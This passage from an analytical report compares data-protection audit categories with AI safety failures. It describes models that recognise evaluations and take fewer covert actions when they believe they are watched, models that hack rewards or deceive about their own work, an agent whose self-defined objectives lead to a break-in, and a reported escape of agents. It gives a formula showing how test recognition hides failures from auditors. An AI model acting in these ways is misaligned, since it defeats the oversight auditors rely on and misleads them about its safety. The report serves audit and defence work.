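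In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that given a random test and a random real conversation, it would pick out the test 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

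Schoen and colleagues changed how aware a model was of being tested, and found that it took fewer covert actions when it was more aware and more when it was less aware. This is evidence that the model behaves differently in tests, which its ability to recognise a test when asked would not prove. The result also casts some doubt on their own figure of 0.4 per cent, because part of the improvement could come from the model becoming better at spotting tests.

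This class of failure is the hardest to audit because it makes the audit's evidence unreliable. An auditor can find most of the other failures with a suitable test, but here such a test may produce the wrong result, and repeating it makes the auditor more confident in that result.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. The auditor will then observe this failure rate:

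observed rate = *p* × (1 − *r*)

If the agent fails in 1 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves safely in those, the observed failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 test runs is then about 74 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if the agent recognised no tests. An auditor who sees no failures would normally conclude that the true rate is at most about 1 per cent, but the correct limit here is about 10 per cent. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, and if it recognises all of them, no number of runs will reveal the failures.

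The nearest data protection category is again statistical accuracy testing. The EDPS wants institutions to keep validating a system after launch, which can reveal that the input data have changed. This validation does not cover a system that changes its behaviour because someone is checking it. Barberá's probability scale could make matters worse, because it reserves its lowest level, "unlikely", for risks that have never been seen to materialise. The risk from a model that behaves well only in tests would therefore be rated "unlikely".

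Some privacy measures may also make it easier for a model to distinguish tests from real use. The EDPS recommends synthetic data, which imitate the statistics of real data without describing real people. If an auditor builds a test from invented customers with implausibly neat records, the model may detect that it is a test. Real tasks with names and other details carefully replaced would be more convincing, but someone would have to check that the people in them are no longer identifiable.

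An auditor can also depend less on tests by comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in logs of real use. A clearly higher rate in the logs is a warning sign. The auditor can also examine controls outside the model, which doesn't require knowing whether the model classifies its input as a test.

### The newest guidance on agents

The failures above might be missing only from older documents. The ICO's working paper dates from 2022, when few organisations used agents. Regulators have since written about newer systems, so their recent publications are a fairer test.

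The EDPS guidance of November 2025 lists 15 risks, including bias, leaks of training data and systems that nobody can explain, but not deception, reward hacking or test recognition. Barberá discusses agents stage by stage, but mainly asks where sensitive data could escape. For a travel agent that books flights and hotels, she considers the data it sends to the airline rather than whether it might buy too many tickets. She does mention that false outputs become more likely as more agents work together.

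The ICO's first report on agents, *Tech futures* (January 2026), names eight new risks, such as overly broad purposes, agents that use more personal information than they need, and new cybersecurity threats. Seven of the eight concern the handling of personal information or people's rights over it. The ICO did not intend the report as guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

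In October 2026, the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the ICO's definition, under which an agent may pursue "intermediate, self-defined objectives". Such objectives could lead an agent from a request for medical statistics to a break-in. The ICO asks about six data protection subjects, including security, transparency and fairness, but not about whether the objectives themselves are acceptable.

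The ICO's views on security go furthest towards covering the safety failures that data-protection categories miss. It warns that security failures or malicious instructions could spread across connected systems, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It wants organisations to choose an agent's degree of autonomy deliberately, suggests registering every agent with an owner, a purpose and a set of permissions, and mentions human approval for high-risk actions. These controls would limit an agent whatever data it handled. An auditor could use them almost unchanged in a safety audit by checking the register against the agents that are running.

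*The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), by the law firm TLT, reports that the regulator has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests of AI agents. The same passage mentions the escape of OpenAI's agents.

William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, has made the broadest statement so far. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (2026), he says he expects organisations to reduce the risks of harm to users and "the wider public", which could include bystanders. However, he presents this as part of complying with data protection law, so the expectation still depends on the use of personal data. The ICO is also studying companion chatbots, and its guidance on agents is due in spring 2027.

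The gap is therefore narrowing for agents' permissions, but these publications give an auditor almost nothing to check about reward hacking, deception or test recognition.

### How many AI risks concern privacy?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published lists of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first edition contained 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into seven domains. Later editions have more than doubled the number of risks.

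In the first edition, privacy and security accounted for 14 per cent of the entries, but that share includes attacks on AI systems, so privacy alone would be smaller. The largest domain, at 24 per cent, was the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Discrimination and toxic content made up 16 per cent. If an auditor counts all the discrimination and toxic content entries as fairness issues, data protection directly covers at most about 30 per cent of the entries.

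That figure is a poor measure of how much harm a privacy audit would miss. The repository counts risks as documents describe them, so ten documents that describe the same leak can produce ten entries. A fatal failure and a minor one count equally, and a document that divides bias into 20 types adds more entries than one that treats it as a single risk.

By a different measure, however, the two categories are almost equally prominent. Privacy and security appeared in 68 per cent of the documents, and AI system safety in 76 per cent.

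Incident counts would have other flaws. Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a customer than about a model that quietly cheats in a test. The counts also can't be turned into rates without figures on how much people used the systems. The repository is best used as a checklist. An auditor can go through its domains and note any that the audit plan doesn't test.

### Privacy failures that a safety audit overlooks

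Safety audits can also miss data-protection failures. A model may refuse every dangerous request and still have been trained on medical records that its developer had no right to use. An auditor who tested only the model's behaviour would miss this. Barberá lists a similar case, in which a developer doesn't protect its training data because it wrongly believes they are anonymous.

Deletion is another example. The EDPS describes a Jane Doe who wants her data removed from a neural network. Nobody can identify which numbers in the model represent her, and those numbers may also represent other people. The developer can retrain the model without her data, which is expensive, or filter her details out of its answers, which leaves them in the model. Either way, the model's safety scores would probably stay the same.

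Safety controls can also create privacy failures. To detect a cyberattack split across several conversations, or a user's growing delusion, a developer has to keep conversations and link them to a person. This intensifies the conflict between safety and privacy auditors over how long to keep logs.

### Coverage of the eight failure classes

The ratings below assume that the auditor applies the categories as regulators wrote them. A rating of "in part" means that the category would lead the auditor to some of the failures in that class or to a control that limits them.

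| Failure class | Nearest category | What it catches | What it leaves out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction without personal data | Accuracy | False statements about a person | Errors about drugs, machines, laws or money | Missed |
| Harm to bystanders | DPIA | Risks to people whose data the system uses | People it cannot identify; usually also whether the system avoids hitting them | In part |
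| Dangerous help to a malicious user | Security | Intruders; very large numbers of requests | Customers who misuse a working system | Mostly missed |
| Reward hacking | Statistical accuracy | Missing tests; bad scores | Good scores that the system got by cheating | Missed |
| Deception | Transparency | Misleading privacy notices; reasoning logs may reveal some cases | False reports by the model about its own work | Mostly missed |
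| Test recognition | Statistical accuracy | Changes in the input data after launch | Good behaviour that occurs only in tests | Missed; also weakens the evidence on other failures |
| Failures among many agents | Data-flow map, division of roles, security | Spread of false personal data; excessive permissions | Lost instructions and group behaviour | In part |
| Gradual psychological harm | Fairness, rules on health data | Misuse of what users reveal about their health | Flattery, dependence and worsening delusions | In part |
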